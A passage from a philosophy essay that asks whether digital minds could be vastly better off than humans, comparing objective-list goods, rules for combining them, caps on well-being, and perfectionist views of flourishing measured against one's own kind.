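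Aristotle gives several reasons for the limit. Friends live together, and nobody can divide themselves among many people. A person's friends must also be friends with one another if they are all to spend their days together. This becomes harder quickly as the group grows, because every pair has to get on, and a group of ten people contains 45 pairs while a group of a hundred contains 4,950. Aristotle adds that it is hard to share the joys and sorrows of many people, since one friend might be celebrating while another is in mourning. He also observes that the famous friendships are always between two people, and that those who are intimate with everyone seem to be no one's friend.

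Some of these limits come from human time and attention, but running a mind faster would not remove them. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours lives through a thousand subjective weeks in one calendar week, but each subjective week has no more hours for friends than one of our weeks. Such a mind could keep up more friendships only if the friendships survived longer gaps between meetings, which might be possible for minds that never forget anything.

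A mind that could give a hundred conversations its full attention at once would have an advantage in friendship, since it could celebrate with one friend while grieving with another. But if the part that is celebrating is unaware of the part that is grieving, this seems to be a hundred minds with one friend each rather than one mind with a hundred friends. In that case, no single mind has an unusual number of friends.

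Other limits may belong to friendship itself. Being someone's friend involves giving them some priority over other people. If two friends need help at the same time, a loyal friend may have to let one of them down, and this will happen more often to people with more friends. A very capable mind could help many people at once, so it would face fewer of these conflicts, but even it couldn't give everyone priority over everyone else.

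Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic. They tentatively suggest that friendship might "be boiled down" to constituents such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of past interaction, which engineers could reassemble in a more efficient form. Digital minds could then have more, deeper and longer friendships than humans do. However, the three constituents have different limits.

Loyalty seems to have an intrinsic maximum, since a friend who would never betray you under any circumstances can't become more loyal. Some humans come close to this. Understanding a particular friend also has a maximum, which is to understand them completely, but humans are further from it. After thirty years of marriage, the vet's husband still misreads her sometimes, while two digital minds that could inspect each other's thoughts might never misread each other. But this gain has a limit unless the friends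 keep becoming more complex, so that there is always more to understand.

A shared history has no maximum, because two friends can always spend another year together. It is also the part of friendship that engineers would find hardest to supply in advance. They could give two new minds detailed memories of a long friendship, but the memories would be false if the events never happened. An objective-list theorist who thinks that false beliefs aren't knowledge can similarly say that false memories aren't a shared history. Copying two real friends is less clear-cut, because the events that the copies remember did happen. Whether they happened *to the copies* depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

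Friendship is also probably more than the sum of these parts. Two spies who have watched each other for decades may understand each other perfectly, have a long history, and be loyal to each other under some bargain, without being friends. They presumably lack affection, which raises the question about love that Plantinga left open. If people could always love each other more, friendships might deepen without limit. But if love means caring about someone fully for their own sake, a devoted friend may already have reached the maximum.

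Humans with a few devoted friends are therefore probably close to the upper limit for loyalty, and may be close to the limit for love. Digital minds and their friends could understand each other better and stay friends for much longer. Their friendships would be *vastly* better than ours only if extra centuries of company or thousands of extra friends kept adding value at roughly the original rate. If Aristotle is right about the number of friends, extra friends wouldn't keep adding value at that rate.

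### Achievement

Achievement looks like the hardest good to limit. Bradford's examples in *Achievement* (2016) include running a marathon, writing a novel and baking a perfect soufflé. Nobody could improve on a perfect soufflé, but a cook who has baked one can attempt something more ambitious.

Hurka measures achievement the same way as knowledge, except that the items are goals and the lower ones are means to the higher ones. A goal that someone reaches through two intermediate goals, each of which requires two smaller ones, again gives a total of 17, while seven unrelated successes give 7. The goal doesn't have to be important, which is why he is interested in games. Getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, but golf is difficult, and he thinks difficult activities are good in themselves.

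There is no limit to how many levels a plan can have, so on this model achievement has no maximum. Shulman and Bostrom draw on the model in describing digital "super-achievers", whose motivation and attention never lapse. But Hurka allows that a plan may have little value if its smaller goals are all of the same repetitive type, so these minds couldn't raise their scores just by repeating themselves. He also suggests giving extra value to precision and to goals that involve many things at once, as when a chess player considers the whole board. A digital mind could presumably outdo humans in both.

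In the model, failure also reduces the value of an achievement. If the top goal of the small hierarchy fails through bad luck, its 7 units are lost and 10 remain. The vet's achievement is reduced in the same way, since she completed many smaller tasks but didn't produce a true history.

Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka about games. He argues in his half of the paper that the main good in playing them is play, not achievement. If he is right, our admiration for golfers and chess players gives less support to the idea that difficulty is good in itself. But Hurka also relies on ordinary judgements about achievement. Building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale, and difficulty seems to be a large part of the reason.

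Achievement may be limited by a shortage of important problems, even if nothing in the concept of achievement limits it. Hurka thinks that an achievement is better if it produces something good, so a political reformer who frees a nation achieves more than someone who wins an equally difficult chess tournament. If people could cure diseases by pushing a button, doctors could practise medicine only as a game, and their efforts would lack the value that comes from actually curing someone. A civilisation with very capable digital minds might solve most of its important problems quickly. Its members could still play enormously complicated games, but their achievements would lack the value that our best ones gain from solving important problems.

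All of this assumes that an achievement's value comes from its complexity. Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that achievements are valuable for their difficulty, because overcoming it exercises the will, which she regards as a characteristic human capacity. According to Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), Bradford understands difficulty as the agent's own effort. Tying one's shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it may be one for somebody with advanced Parkinson's disease. Likewise, a third-grader who solves a simple equation may achieve as much as a brilliant mathematician who discovers a new proof, if they try equally hard.

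On this view, greater ability makes the same feats worth less. Proving a theorem would be a great achievement for a human mathematician who needed ten years of hard work to do it, but a trivial one for a digital mind that needed one second. Shulman and Bostrom's super-achievers would also lose something because their motivation never flags, and a large part of effort is making oneself continue when motivation fails.

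However, Bradford's view doesn't make achievement bounded. The digital mind could take on problems that were difficult even for it, and its achievement would then depend on how much effort it could make. If we measure effort as a share of what the agent is capable of, no digital mind can make more effort than a marathon runner who gives everything. If we measure it as an amount, a mind with a stronger will or a longer life could exert more. Hirji's examples compare amounts of effort, so the second reading seems more natural, but it requires a common scale of effort for very different minds. Desire theorists have the same difficulty with the strength of desires.

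Measuring effort as an amount also has a strange implication for engineers. They could give a mind great achievements without giving it any impressive abilities, just by making simple tasks enormously hard for it. In one of Bradford's cases, which Hirji describes, Smith and Jones write equally good novels, but Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks that Jones has the greater achievement. That may be true, but it would be odd to make digital minds better off by arranging for them to struggle as he did. (Bradford could reply that the suffering does them more harm than the achievement does them good.)

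Hirji objects that Bradford overlooks abilities other than the will. She imagines two gifted poets in Elizabethan England, William and his sister Judith. William has an education and time to write, and he produces masterpieces. Judith is burdened with housework, ridiculed and forced to marry, and her sonnets are mediocre. On Bradford's view, if Judith struggled harder, her achievement has more essential value, although a better product can add other kinds of value. Hirji thinks that injustice prevented Judith from achieving what she could have. She also argues that effortlessness can make a performance better, as it does for some highly skilled people.

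Hirji instead proposes that an achievement must test the limit of one of the agent's important capacities, such as will, creativity or intellect. Greater ability then no longer counts against a digital mind. But a third-grader can also work at the limit of her capacities, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether someone with a higher limit achieves more. Humans can do as well as anyone if only reaching one's limit matters, but if the height of the limit matters too, digital minds could achieve far more than we can.

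On Hurka's model, ability is an advantage because it allows more complicated plans, whereas on Bradford's view it is an advantage only if it comes with more effort. A mind that found everything easy would therefore achieve almost nothing on Bradford's view. Neither view implies an upper bound without a further premise, such as that effort counts only as a share of the effort each agent can make.

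### Virtue

A designed mind could be maximally virtuous from the start. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sinless mind that would begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation. Plantinga suggests that if a being always did what was morally right, no other being could surpass it in that respect. On this measure, the maximum is the same for every mind.

How close humans come to perfect virtue depends on how we measure it. If virtue requires never acting wrongly, no human has it. But if it is the share of occasions on which someone acts rightly, and a decent person does so 95% of the time, a perfect mind is only about 1.05 times as virtuous. One problem with this measure is that a mind that has been running for one second and has done nothing wrong would already be perfectly virtuous. It would be strange to admire its character as much as that of someone who had acted rightly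 through fifty difficult years.

Perhaps virtue also includes doing more good than morality requires, and that has no obvious maximum because people could in principle always give more to others. A digital mind that spent a million years helping people would have done far more good than any human saint. But its character might be no better, since a human saint with the same opportunities might have done the same.

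On Hurka's account of virtue, if something is good, loving it for the property that makes it good is a further good. For example, if a neighbour's happiness is good, being glad that she is happy is also good, and he calls this gladness benevolence. A mind that could attend to a billion people separately and be glad that each is happy would have far more benevolence than a human, who can hardly keep track of a few dozen.

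The principle also applies to its own results. If being glad about the neighbour's happiness is good, then loving that gladness is good, and so is loving that love, and so on without end. Virtue could still have a limit if each step is worth enough less than the one before. For example, if loving something is always worth half as much as the thing loved, all the steps together never add more than the neighbour's happiness is worth.

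Some virtues also depend on bad things happening. Hurka cites G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, because it would contain no pain. A perfectly motivated mind in such a world would be ready to feel compassion but would never have occasion to. It could still have perfect virtue if this readiness is enough, but not if virtue has to be exercised.

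It is also unclear whether virtue is good for the person who has it. Hooker counts friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, pleasure and autonomy as elements of well-being, but denies that living a morally good life is one. If he is right, an engineered mind's moral perfection would not in itself make its life better. So a list theorist who argues that well-being is limited because virtue has a maximum must first show that virtue belongs on the list.

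The table sets out how the four goods compare.

| Good | Does it have a maximum? | How near do humans come? | What could a more capable mind add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, knowing every truth, but no finite mind can reach it. Explanatory knowledge has no clear limit. | Far away, except perhaps in self-knowledge | More subjects, and deeper explanations if there are any |
| Friendship | Loyalty has one, and so does understanding of a particular friend. Shared history does not. Love is unclear, and the number of friends may have an ideal range. | Close in loyalty, less close in understanding | Better mutual understanding and longer friendships. More friends may not help. |
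| Achievement | No, if complexity is what counts. Yes, if effort counts as a share of what the agent can do. | Far below what is possible in complexity. At the maximum, or close to it, in share of effort. | More intricate plans, but nothing for feats it finds easy if effort is what counts |
| Virtue | Yes, if it means always acting rightly from perfect motives. Perhaps not, if it grows with the amount of good that someone loves or does. | Fairly close in share of right actions, but nobody has a perfect record | A perfect record from the start, and care for many more people |

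## How several goods combine into one level of well-being

Even if one good on the list has a maximum, well-being as a whole has one only under some rules for combining the goods. Suppose friendship and knowledge are the only goods, and both are measured on a common scale. The best possible friendships score 1. The vet has such friendships, and her knowledge also scores 1. A digital mind has equally good friendships, but its knowledge scores 10,000.

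| Rule for combining friendship (F) and knowledge (K) | The vet | The digital mind | Upper bound as K grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: (F + K)/2 | 1 | About 5,000 | None |
| Geometric mean: √(F × K) | 1 | 100 | None |
| Harmonic mean: 2/(1/F + 1/K) | 1 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| The lesser of F and K | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If well-being is the average of knowledge and friendship, the two goods can replace each other at a fixed rate. The digital mind could lose all its friends and its well-being would drop only from 5,000.5 to 5,000. If well-being is the geometric mean instead, a life without friends scores 0 whatever else it contains, and doubling either good multiplies well-being by about 1.4. Knowledge counts for less than it does in the average, but enough of it can still raise a mind with friends to any level of well-being.

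If well-being is the harmonic mean of the goods, the scarcest good matters most, and extra knowledge can never quite double the vet's well-being. Under the last rule, well-being equals the level of the scarcest good, so the digital mind gains nothing from knowing more than the vet does.

All four rules belong to one family:

W = ((F<sup>*p*</sup> + K<sup>*p*</sup>)/2)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The formula gives the average when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lesser of the two goods as *p* approaches −∞. If friendship can't exceed 1, well-being has an upper bound whenever *p* is negative, but the bound may be high. It is 2 when *p* = −1 and 1,024 when *p* = −0.1. So the sceptic needs a rule on which a shortage of one good limits well-being severely, not just somewhat.

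Even the strictest rule helps the sceptic only if humans have enough of the other goods. Suppose the vet has the best friendships, which are worth as much as 1,000 units of knowledge, but only one unit of knowledge. Her well-being is then 1, the level of her lowest good. A digital mind with equally good friendships and 1,000 units of knowledge would be a thousand times as well off.

### Well-rounded lives

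The rules with an upper bound have something in common with the popular idea that a good life is well rounded. In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton takes up Hurka's 1987 proposal that how well a life goes depends on the balance between goods as well as their quantity. Hammerton compares an exceptional moral leader, who has little time for learning, art or the people she loves, with someone who does moderately well in all these areas. If both lives contain the same total quantity of goods, the well-rounded one seems better for the person living it.

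Hurka goes further and thinks that a balanced life can be better than a lopsided one with a larger total. In Hammerton's example, five units each of two goods might be better than three of one and eight of the other. The average ranks the lopsided life higher (5.5 against 5), but the geometric mean ranks the balanced life higher (5 against about 4.9). The geometric mean has no upper bound, so we can care about balance without accepting a limit on well-being.

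Hurka (2019) makes a similar concession in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*. He describes a "balancing" theory, on which a good matters more the less of it you have compared with other goods. Someone who has had much more pleasure than knowledge would gain more from a little knowledge than from a large increase in pleasure. But he grants that a life with an immense amount of pleasure and nothing else could still, in theory, be ideal. With balancing, it takes more of a good to improve a life that has only that good, but a digital mind might be able to get enough of it.

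A stronger penalty for imbalance would create a bound. Hammerton suggests that each further bit of imbalance may do more harm than the one before. One formula with this feature is

W = F + K − (F − K)²/10

If friendship is at 5, well-being is 10 when knowledge is also at 5. It rises to 12.5 when knowledge reaches 10, then falls to 2.5 when knowledge reaches 20. A mind whose friendships can't exceed 5 therefore has a maximum well-being of 12.5, but only because learning beyond 10 units would make its life worse. It is hard to believe that a mind with 20 units of knowledge would be better off forgetting half of what it knew, even if its friendships stayed the same. Hammerton takes no position on whether balance can ever justify giving up some of one good without gaining any of another.

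Hammerton's main proposal may be more useful to the sceptic. He thinks well-being and meaning in life come from the same goods, but balance matters only to well-being. On this view, Einstein's life was extremely meaningful because it contained so much knowledge, creativity and achievement, and spreading the same quantity over more areas would not have made it more meaningful. If this is right, a digital mind with 10,000 units of knowledge might have an extremely meaningful life, which we might mistake for a life that is extremely good *for the mind*. This would explain why its life impresses us, but it wouldn't show how much lower its well-being was.

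### Could a digital mind be well rounded?

Balance might be a practical obstacle even if it sets no limit. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build minds that never tire of their pleasures. Mathers replies in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that such a mind might repeat one experience forever because it would never get bored. A hedonist may not mind, but on a list theory that requires balance, this mind might be worse off than a human. He also objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't consider whether maximizing one good in a mind would leave it with very little of the others.

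In humans, pursuing one good can certainly get in the way of another. Charles Darwin found that years of scientific work had destroyed his taste for poetry. Hammerton quotes the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who thought the sacrifice worthwhile. Darwin's health allowed him at most three hours of work a day, so an hour spent on politics or philanthropy would have meant an hour less for biology. Darwin was less sure, and reportedly told one of his daughters that if he had his life again, he would make it a rule to read a few lines of poetry every day.

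That rule is a good reply to Mathers. Boredom makes us switch between goods, but we can also switch because we think our lives need more of one of them. A digital mind could follow such a rule more reliably than Darwin would have, and it might have far more than three working hours a day. Its designers could also give it several goals from the start, so that it didn't pursue one at the expense of the rest.

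If a mind had 10,000 units of both friendship and knowledge, it would score 10,000 under all four rules in the table. Balance limits well-being only if at least one essential good stops growing. Friendship is probably the sceptic's best candidate, since loyalty has a maximum and thousands of extra friends may add little. But the sceptic must then believe that friendship limits how much every other good can add, so that a mind with perfect friendships gains almost nothing from understanding a thousand new sciences. The ideal of a well-rounded life doesn't require such a strong claim. We can regret Darwin's neglect of poetry and still think that each of his discoveries made his life better.

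### Caps on what each good can contribute

A cap limits how much a good can contribute to well-being, however much of it a life contains. Larry Temkin developed a capped model for the goodness of whole outcomes, in which each ideal, such as equality, can add only a limited amount. He compared it to gymnastics scoring, in which each part of a routine could once earn only a certain number of points. The sport now caps the execution score but not the difficulty score, so the total has no upper limit. Well-being would also have no upper limit if it were the sum of several capped goods and one uncapped good.

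Temkin's model isn't about single lives, but in *Aggregation within lives* (2009) he argued that principles against simply adding up value sometimes apply within a life as well as between lives. For example, we might doubt that any number of tasty cheeseburgers could make up for a life without love. A cap on the total value that cheeseburgers can add to a life would explain why they couldn't.

Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, examines a similar thought about lives with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but also with knowledge, friendship and other goods. Some philosophers think a life without pleasure can never be good for the person living it. Pummer finds a weaker claim more plausible: once such a life contains a certain amount of pain, its well-being can't exceed some finite level, however much knowledge and friendship we add. This claim seems even harder to deny if the person is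 in severe pain at every moment.

The constraint doesn't directly limit happy digital minds, but it becomes relevant to them when we try to explain why it holds. Suppose there is a threshold of pain, and other goods can raise well-being without limit only in lives below it. Take two lives without pleasure that differ only in that one is just below the threshold and the other, with slightly more pain, is just on it. If we give both lives the same enormous amount of knowledge, the first can become millions of times better than the second. Pummer finds it very hard to believe that so little pain could make this difference. Saying that the threshold is vague may not help, since on two leading theories of vagueness a sharp cut-off exists somewhere, even if we can't say where.

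One could avoid a threshold by claiming that no life can contain more than a certain amount of knowledge or friendship. Pummer replies that a life could always be longer, or the person living it could think faster. An omnipotent being could presumably fit as much knowledge as it liked into a life one second long. So he considers a cap on how much these goods contribute to well-being, rather than on how much of them a life can contain.

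In Pummer's illustration, all the goods other than pleasure can together add at most 1,000 to a life. Five units of them add 300, 200 units add 999, 500 units add 999.99 and 20 million units add 999.999. Going from 5 to 200 units therefore adds 699, while going from 500 to 20 million adds only 0.009. Pummer finds this implausible too, because it is odd that nearly 20 million extra units should make virtually no difference to one life if 195 can transform another.

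A sceptic could reply that this is just what it means for goods to saturate. That is fair if the units count things like facts and friends, because the ten-thousandth friend may well add nothing to well-being. It is less convincing if the units already measure how much good a life contains, because it is then unclear why most of that good would benefit no one.

The cap could also depend on how much pleasure a life contains. If we replace friendship with pleasure in the harmonic mean, knowledge can never raise well-being above twice the amount of pleasure. Knowledge then adds nothing to a life without pleasure and very little to a life with a tiny amount, so there is no sudden jump between the two. (The geometric mean does have one, because any pleasure at all lets knowledge raise well-being without limit.) But a cap of this kind doesn't bound well-being in general, since engineers could raise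 the cap by giving a mind more pleasure.

Pummer concludes that the problems with thresholds and caps count in favour of hedonism. This does not help the sceptic, because pleasure has no obvious maximum. Even if every other good has a fixed cap, a mind could still become vastly better off through pleasure, unless pleasure is capped too.

### Whether caps have a reason of their own

These arguments support caps mainly by showing that caps prevent unwelcome results. That is a reasonable ground for adopting a theory, but it gives no reason to put the cap near the human level. A cap a trillion times higher than any level a human has reached would also prevent endless knowledge from making a life of constant pain endlessly good. Pummer's constraint likewise requires only that the limit be finite.

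A cap near the human level would need further support, which might come from the idea that people can have enough. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds this idea attractive for pleasure and contentment. If you have had a good lunch and feel fine, you do nothing wrong by not fetching a free chocolate bar you would enjoy. But Hurka is describing a limit on what we ought to do. Against Raz, he argues that a happy person can still become happier, unlike a perfectly round circle, which can't become rounder.

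He also thinks the idea of having enough doesn't suit knowledge and achievement. Someone with Bach's or Einstein's talent might reach any ordinary standard of achievement with little effort, and it would be strange if they then had no self-interested reason to continue. This doesn't prove that further achievements would keep improving their lives at the same rate. But the idea of having enough is least plausible for knowledge and achievement, which are the goods a digital mind could have in the greatest quantities.

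Hybrid theories, on which knowledge or love benefits us only if we want or enjoy it, may offer a better reason for a limit. Hurka points out that we have to enjoy the good itself. If someone is bored by poetry and reads it while enjoying a massage, the massage doesn't make the reading better for them. This requirement would explain why a person who memorised a million facts might gain so little, since nobody could take an interest in them all. The limit would also apply to digital minds, but it would vary from one mind to another, since a larger mind might enjoy far more of what it knew.

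The rule for combining goods may differ from person to person. In *Aggregating Personal Value*, Frugé argues that the way goods combine in a person's life depends on which way of combining them that person values. He thinks subjectivists should accept this for the same reason they think knowledge benefits only those who value it. If the vet cares about having a balanced life and a digital mind cares only about the sum of its goods, then on Frugé's view the same goods could be worth far more to the digital mind than to her.

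This would make it very easy to create enormous well-being. Engineers could take a mind that has perfect friendships and 10,000 units of knowledge but thinks a life is only as good as its poorest part, and make it value the average instead. Its well-being would rise from 1 to about 5,000 without it gaining any knowledge or friends. That seems too easy, which is some reason to doubt that attitudes alone determine how goods combine. But if Frugé is right, a rule that limits the well-being of people who care about balance needn't limit the well-being of minds that don't.

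## Perfectionism and flourishing measured by one's own kind

Perfectionists hold that a being does well by fulfilling its nature, which neither the vet nor a digital mind can change just by valuing different things. Complete fulfilment would then be an upper bound, but on some versions of the theory, complete fulfilment is impossible. Even if a being can completely fulfil its nature, it may still be much worse off than a being of another kind.

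### Completing a nature or developing it

*Perfection and Success* (von Kriegstein, 2024) divides the standard version of perfectionism into three parts. The first is the principle that it is good for human beings to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature. The second is an account of which capacities are central, and the third of what developing and exercising them involves. Together these should produce a list of what is good for us.

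In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing distinguishes two ways of understanding what it is to fulfill one's nature. One is developing or exercising one's capacities, and the other is succeeding as the kind of being one is. He gives the example of the Californian coastal redwood, which has to grow several hundred feet tall to flourish. Suppose a redwood is 300 feet tall and perfectly healthy. If flourishing means being a complete redwood, this tree already flourishes fully, and a 3,000-foot redwood wouldn't flourish any more than it does. But if flourishing means growing as much as possible, the 3,000-foot redwood flourishes far more.

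Completeness has an end point by definition. Development has one if we measure it as a share of what a being could become, but perhaps not if we measure it as an amount. Whether knowledge and satisfied desire have an end point depends on the same choice of measure.

A complete human is hard to define because people have different talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that some do well to concentrate on art and others on theoretical study or athletics. A violinist who practises for eight hours a day will leave many of her other capacities undeveloped. If completeness requires only a decent level of each central capacity, then many people are complete or nearly so, including the vet. Nobody has ever come close if it requires the highest possible level of every capacity, because no life is long enough. The sceptic about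 vastly better digital lives needs the less demanding standard, because only that standard puts flourishing humans near the top. But it also implies that Einstein gained nothing by developing his theoretical abilities beyond a decent level.

Perfectionism might not imply an upper bound even if it requires succeeding as the kind of being one is. Prinzing argues that the theory explains *why* certain things are good for us and can be combined with any view about what those things are. A hedonist could say that people are fundamentally subjects of experience, so they succeed as what they are by having good experiences. If experiences can always be more pleasant, a subject of experience can never completely succeed.

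### Hurka's measures of perfection

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the best-known version of the theory that more development is always better. According to Haji's *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (2010), the book's fundamental moral principle requires us to promote the *greatest* development of human nature in everyone. Hurka looks for human nature in the properties we couldn't exist without. He finds three kinds of perfection there: physical, which concerns the body; theoretical, which concerns our beliefs; and practical, which concerns our goals. He thinks theoretical and practical perfection are about equally valuable and physical perfection is less valuable than either.

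Physical perfection is probably the most likely of the three to have an upper limit, at least for health, since a heart that works perfectly can't work any better. Athletic ability is different, because a runner could always be faster. A digital mind without a body would have no physical perfection, but on Hurka's ranking that would be the least serious of the three perfections to lack.

Theoretical perfection consists in having many justified true beliefs that are related to one another in complex ways. One of Hurka's measures of their quality is the explanatory hierarchy, which has no upper limit. Another is extent, which makes a belief worth more if it covers more space, time and objects. The belief that all bodies attract one another covers the whole universe, whereas beliefs about medieval settlement in one valley cover only that valley. A schoolchild who understands gravity therefore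 already has a belief of about the greatest possible extent. The extent of a single belief may have a maximum that humans can reach, but the number of beliefs does not.

Hurka applies the same measures to goals, where humans fall far short of what is possible. The vet's most extensive goal might be to keep the valley's herds healthy for thirty years. A digital mind that looked after all the forests on a planet for a million years would have achieved a far more extensive goal.

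However, these measures are purely formal, so they don't take into account what a goal is for. A digital mind that moved one pebble on every planet in the galaxy would have achieved a goal of enormous extent, but this is hard to see as good for it unless it at least cared about the pebbles. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, imagines a man who finds intellectual activity completely hollow but enjoys his work as a carpenter and plays softball in the evenings. Studying organic chemistry for its own sake would develop his theoretical capacities but doesn't seem to benefit him. A digital mind with huge intellectual powers and no interest in using them might be in the same position.

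Von Kriegstein's main objection to perfectionism is that it can't explain why success matters. Someone with misleading evidence may reason just as well as someone who ends up with knowledge, and a well-made plan can fail through bad luck. In both cases the person has fully exercised their capacities. Perfectionists could reply that success adds nothing, and von Kriegstein thinks they should, though this is highly counterintuitive.

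If that reply is right, superhuman perfection would be easier to produce. Engineers wouldn't need to give a digital mind a real planet to look after, because a simulated planet would exercise its capacities just as much, as long as the mind justifiably believed the planet was real.

### The same degree of flourishing in different kinds

Suppose each kind of being has a highest level of development that its nature allows, and that we can measure these levels on a common scale. In the table, an oyster, a dog, a human and a digital mind have each reached 90% of the highest level for their kind. The numbers are invented, and we assume that the oyster and the digital mind have well-being.

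| | Highest level its nature allows | Level it has reached | Share of its nature fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Dog | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Human | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Digital mind | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |

If well-being is the share of its nature that a being has fulfilled, all four are equally well off. None of them could be much better off than it is now, because the maximum is 100% for every kind. The sceptic wants to say the same about humans and digital minds.

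If well-being is the level of development itself, the human is a thousand times as well off as the oyster, and the digital mind is a thousand times as well off as the human. Each kind still has its own maximum, but well-being has no general upper bound unless there is a limit to how much development any possible being's nature could allow.

We often judge animals by the standards of their kind. A vet who says that a dog is doing very well means that it is doing very well for a dog. She may not mean that it is as well off as a human who is doing very well.

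### Being fortunate and being well off

Jeff McMahan gives a way to separate these two judgements. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), he distinguishes a being's level of well-being from what he calls its "fortune", which is how that level compares with some standard appropriate to the being. A contented dog has a fairly low level of well-being, and a human adult at the same level would be very badly off. But the dog isn't unfortunate, because it has a good life for a dog. (The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart reportedly disagreed about cats. When he found his cat asleep in his favourite armchair, he left it there out of pity for its misfortune in being a cat.)

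McMahan asks what justice requires us to do for people born with severe cognitive disabilities, and much of his article is about which standard to use in judging whether a being is unfortunate. Many people would compare a being with what is normal for its species. A better version of this standard compares its well-being with the higher levels that its species' normal capacities make possible, rather than with the species' average at the time. The average can't be the standard because there have been periods when nearly everyone's life was nasty and short, and we want to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate then.

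Against this, McMahan imagines a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to have the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces its capacities to those of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It is doing fine by the standard of its species, but it has lost a great deal and seems unfortunate in a way that the other chimpanzees are not.

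McMahan then supposes that such enhancements are heritable and that the enhanced chimpanzees come to outnumber the ordinary ones. This would change what is normal for the species and so make the ordinary chimpanzees unfortunate even though nothing in their own lives had got worse, which he finds absurd.

If we instead compared a being with the best capacities it could have been born with, all of us would count as unfortunate if genetic enhancement could have given us much greater capacities. McMahan ends up preferring a standard based on the individual's own history, which compares a being's well-being with what would be possible given the highest capacities it has ever had or natively had the potential to develop. This explains why Bertrand Russell would be terribly unfortunate if a stroke reduced him to the well-being of a contented dog, while a dog with the same well-being would not be.

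McMahan admits that he can't answer every objection to this view. For example, Russell seems more unfortunate than an infant whose brain damage prevents it from ever developing capacities like his, because losing a capacity seems worse than losing the potential for it. The view also implies that someone born with a severe cognitive disability isn't unfortunate if they never had the potential for greater capacities, which many people will find hard to accept. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's later framework leaves more room for species than he allows, because it already includes a comparative element.

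These disputes are about fortune, and whichever standard is right, meeting it doesn't limit how well off someone can be. McMahan says he isn't unfortunate for being unable to walk on walls as flies do, even though he would be better off if he could. Digital minds might have many advantages of this sort. If so, they could be better off than humans, even if humans aren't unfortunate for lacking them.

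Peter Vallentyne uses a similar idea of fortune in *Of Mice and Men*, a paper about equality and animals. Many people think it matters how well-being is distributed, as in Shelly Kagan's example, discussed by Crummett, where men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. But if mice also count and the aim is equal well-being, we seem to have to transfer enormous resources from humans to mice, since even the happiest mouse is presumably worse off than most people. Vallentyne calls this the "Problematic Conclusion" and suggests that egalitarians should instead care about equal fortune, meaning well-being relative to a being's capacities.

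One simple way to measure fortune is to divide a being's well-being by the most it can have. If a mouse is at 8 out of 10 and a human is at 800 out of 1,000, they are equally fortunate, and equality doesn't require any transfer. If the mouse falls to 5, it becomes less fortunate than the human, but it needs only 3 more units to be equally fortunate again.

On this measure, a digital mind could be very unfortunate and extremely well off at the same time. Suppose it could have a million units of well-being but has only 10,000. Its fortune is 0.01, far below the human's 0.8, but its well-being is 12.5 times as high. McMahan mentions the pity people felt for Michael Jackson during his troubles, as if anything short of perfect bliss were a deprivation for a star. People might one day pity a digital mind in the same way, even though it would be better off than any of them.

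The sceptic could refuse to separate fortune from well-being and insist that being well off is just flourishing by the standard of one's own capacities. On that view, enhancements could easily make a being worse off. Suppose the Superchimp fulfilled 90% of its nature before scientists enhanced it, and 70% of its much richer nature afterwards. It now understands more, has deeper relationships and enjoys a wider range of things, and it has lost nothing it had before. It may be less fortunate, since more is now possible for it, but it is hard to believe its life is going less well.

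### Whether one theory of well-being covers every kind

The sceptic might hope to get a shared upper bound from invariabilism, the view that one theory of well-being covers every kind of being. Eden Lin defends this view in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). He argues that the great differences in nature and capacities among welfare subjects (beings that can fare well or badly) don't support having different theories for them, though he accepts that it is natural to think they do.

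The same goods can explain what is good for both birds and fish, even though birds and fish get them in different ways. Richard Kraut remarks that unimpeded flying is good for birds. Flying isn't good for fish, so his remark seems to support different theories of well-being for different animals. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replies that flying benefits birds because it helps them find food, mate and escape from predators. Fish benefit from swimming freely for much the same reasons.

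Perfectionism might seem to show that different theories of well-being apply to different beings, since a dog's nature differs from a human's. Lin objects that perfectionism is a theory of well-being, so if it is true of every being, one theory applies to them all. Prinzing thinks this objection overlooks his distinction between levels of explanation. On his view, fulfilling one's nature could explain every being's well-being at the deeper level, even if pleasure were the only good for one kind of being and knowledge the only good for another.

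Even if the same theory of well-being applies to everyone, the maximum can differ between beings. The Rethink Priorities report points out that theoretical contemplation could be part of well-being in general even though fish can't engage in it. A perfectionist who accepts a single theory can still say that beings with richer natures have higher maxima. If well-being is the share of one's nature that one has fulfilled, all beings have the same maximum, but that follows from measuring well-being as a share, not from Lin's view that one theory applies to everyone.

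Lin's view is a problem for perfectionists who start from specifically *human* nature. Hurka limits our nature to properties that are essential to us and depend on our being living things. A digital mind may not be a living thing, so it is unclear whether it has a nature to perfect on this account. To apply the theory to digital minds, a perfectionist has to say what their nature would be.

### What the nature of a designed mind would be

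Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could get a *telos* (the end or purpose that a being's nature gives it) from its creator's intentions, or from the evolutionary or other processes that shaped it.

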